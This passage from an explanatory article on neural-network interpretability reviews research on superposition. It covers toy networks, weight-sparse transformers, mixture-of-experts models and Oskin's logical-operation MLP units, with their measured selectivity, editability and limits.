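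The interpretability test could easily miss such hidden features, because the raters looked only at passages where a neuron was highly active. In the toy networks, a neuron with several features looks as if it has only one when judged by the inputs that activate it strongly.

This is still a better-controlled comparison than any between GANs and language models, because it changes the nonlinearity but keeps the data and training task the same. It shows that the readability of neurons depends partly on the architecture. The drop in performance is also evidence for superposition, because lining the features up with neurons shouldn't have made the models perform so much worse if the features had merely been rotated.

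### Fewer connections

Training can also restrict the weights instead of the activations. Barez and colleagues list weight-sparse training among the methods meant to make a network interpretable from the start. OpenAI researchers described transformers trained this way in November 2025. Most of their weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others.

This limit on connections would give even the residual stream special axes. Suppose a neuron reads from two coordinates with weights (1, 0), which takes one connection. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, both weights become about 0.71 in size, so the neuron needs two connections. The rotated version works just as well in an ordinary transformer, but here it uses up an extra connection. Training would therefore favour placing a feature on the coordinates that the relevant neurons can reach.

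But weight sparsity doesn't remove the need for superposition. If the model has more features than units, some units must represent several features, no matter how few connections they have. Sparsity also leaves a network of a given size with fewer weights to use.

### Superposition in mixtures of experts

Chaudhari and colleagues note that Qwen3, Mixtral and Gemini are all mixtures of experts, so this design is relevant to whether very large models have localised features. A component called the router selects which experts process each token.

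Elhage and colleagues gave a reason to expect less superposition in mixture-of-experts models. In an ordinary MLP block, a neuron for German text uses computation even when the text is French, so sharing the neuron with another feature puts that computation to use. A mixture-of-experts model can skip the expert that contains the German neuron, so a single-purpose neuron wastes less computation. The saving is only partial because the model skips whole experts, not single neurons.

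Chaudhari and colleagues tested this by splitting the toy network into experts. For an input x, the router calculates softmax(Rx), where R is a learned matrix, and selects the k experts with the highest values. Each selected expert compresses and rebuilds the list of features as before, and the network combines their outputs. All four networks in the main comparison had 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions in total.

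| Network | Hidden dimensions per expert | Experts used per input | Hidden dimensions used per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20, with no separate experts | – | 20 |
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 experts | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The researchers measured superposition as the number of features stored per hidden dimension, which is 2.5 for a pentagon. The ordinary network had the most superposition, and it fell as the number of experts rose, partly because features in different experts can't interfere. The networks with experts also tended to store fewer features in total. In a smaller comparison with six hidden dimensions, the ordinary network represented ten features and the one with three experts represented eight.

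The ordinary network had a lower error at every level of rarity, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. This is hard to reconcile with the suggestion in the paper's abstract that experts may make models more interpretable "without sacrificing performance". But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the experts used at most a quarter as many hidden dimensions for each input.

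Even with less superposition, many experts had no feature free of it. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 networks with ten experts each, using ordinary random initialisation. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 had no feature free of superposition, 387 had one, and the rest had between two and four. Setting the router's starting weights to assign particular features to each expert reduced the number with none to 335.

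The result is even weaker evidence about individual neurons. When Chaudhari and colleagues call a network more "monosemantic", they mean that its features overlap less, not that each one has its own unit. These toy experts have no nonlinearity on their hidden values, so their axes are arbitrary. Two features could therefore be at right angles inside an expert without lining up with either of its units. The experiments also used artificial features and no language. They support the idea that an architecture can reduce the pressure to share dimensions, but they don't show that a model like Qwen3 has cleaner neurons than an ordinary transformer.

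### Neurons that work like logical operations

Oskin (2026) made a larger change to the MLP block in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*. Each hidden unit calculates two values between 0 and 1, A and B, each measuring how strongly one pattern is present. Half of the units output A × B, which is high only if both patterns are present. The others output A × (1 − B), which is high if the first is present and the second is not. He made a similar change to the values that attention moves between tokens.

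To make A and B easy to read, he wanted them to be close to either 0 or 1, so he added a penalty of v(1 − v) for each value v. This turned most of them into constants. The average penalty is

average of v(1 − v) = μ(1 − μ) − variance

where μ is the average of v. A detector that is 0 half of the time and 1 half of the time has μ = 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its penalty is zero. A value stuck at 1 also has a penalty of zero, and it is easier for training to reach. With this penalty, only 2% of the A and B values in the MLP blocks were still useful detectors.

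Oskin fixed this by adding a second penalty for any value whose variance fell below 0.003. He also let each unit learn its own mixture of the logical operation and a conventional nonlinearity. In the final model, 78% of the A and B values in the MLP blocks counted as "selective", as did 50% of the values in attention. He reports that this 125-million-parameter model performs about as well as a conventional one. He trained each version only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

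A value counts as selective if it is within 0.1 of 0 or 1 more than half the time and has a variance of at least 0.003. This test doesn't show whether the value means anything. The variances are also just above the threshold, and Oskin warns that the percentage of selective values can change by tens of points during training. When he checked what the units add to the residual stream, 38.7% promoted a nameable category of words. This rose to 65.3% when he also allowed for the different axes each layer uses.

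The units allowed precise edits. Oskin edited individual units to promote a chosen word and measured how much this disturbed the model's predictions at positions where the unit was inactive. For the same strength of effect, the disturbance was 184 times smaller than in a conventional model in layers 6 to 8 and 52 times smaller in layers 9 to 11, but only 1.4 times smaller in the first three layers. He also built a unit that responded when both "king" and "France" were present and stayed at zero when only one of them was.

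But not all of the concepts moved onto single units. In layer 10, one unit could detect a new line perfectly, and another detected digits with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A more abstract feature marking the boundaries between clauses and sentences was spread over 21 units, and none of them could reproduce it alone.

To measure how spread out the computation was, Oskin removed the contribution of all the A × B units in a layer, then restored part of it using a limited number of directions. In the first layer, four directions restored 95% of the effect. In layers 9 and 10, it took about 256. Removing any single unit had almost no effect, even though removing all of them throughout the model did noticeable damage.

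Giving each unit a simple operation doesn't necessarily give each concept its own unit. Abstract features remained spread across many units even after the units had changed so much, so the kind of unit can't be the whole explanation. This fits superposition, but the model might also spread those features for other reasons, such as building them from several simpler features.

Oskin reduced the sharing further by adding a penalty on units that are active together. He reports that this reduced one concept from 562 units to a single unit he could edit, without hurting the model's performance on his tests. But the new unit combined many separate inputs, so the computation behind the concept was still spread out. He did not measure whether the model became worse at handling new combinations of concepts, where sharing should help most.
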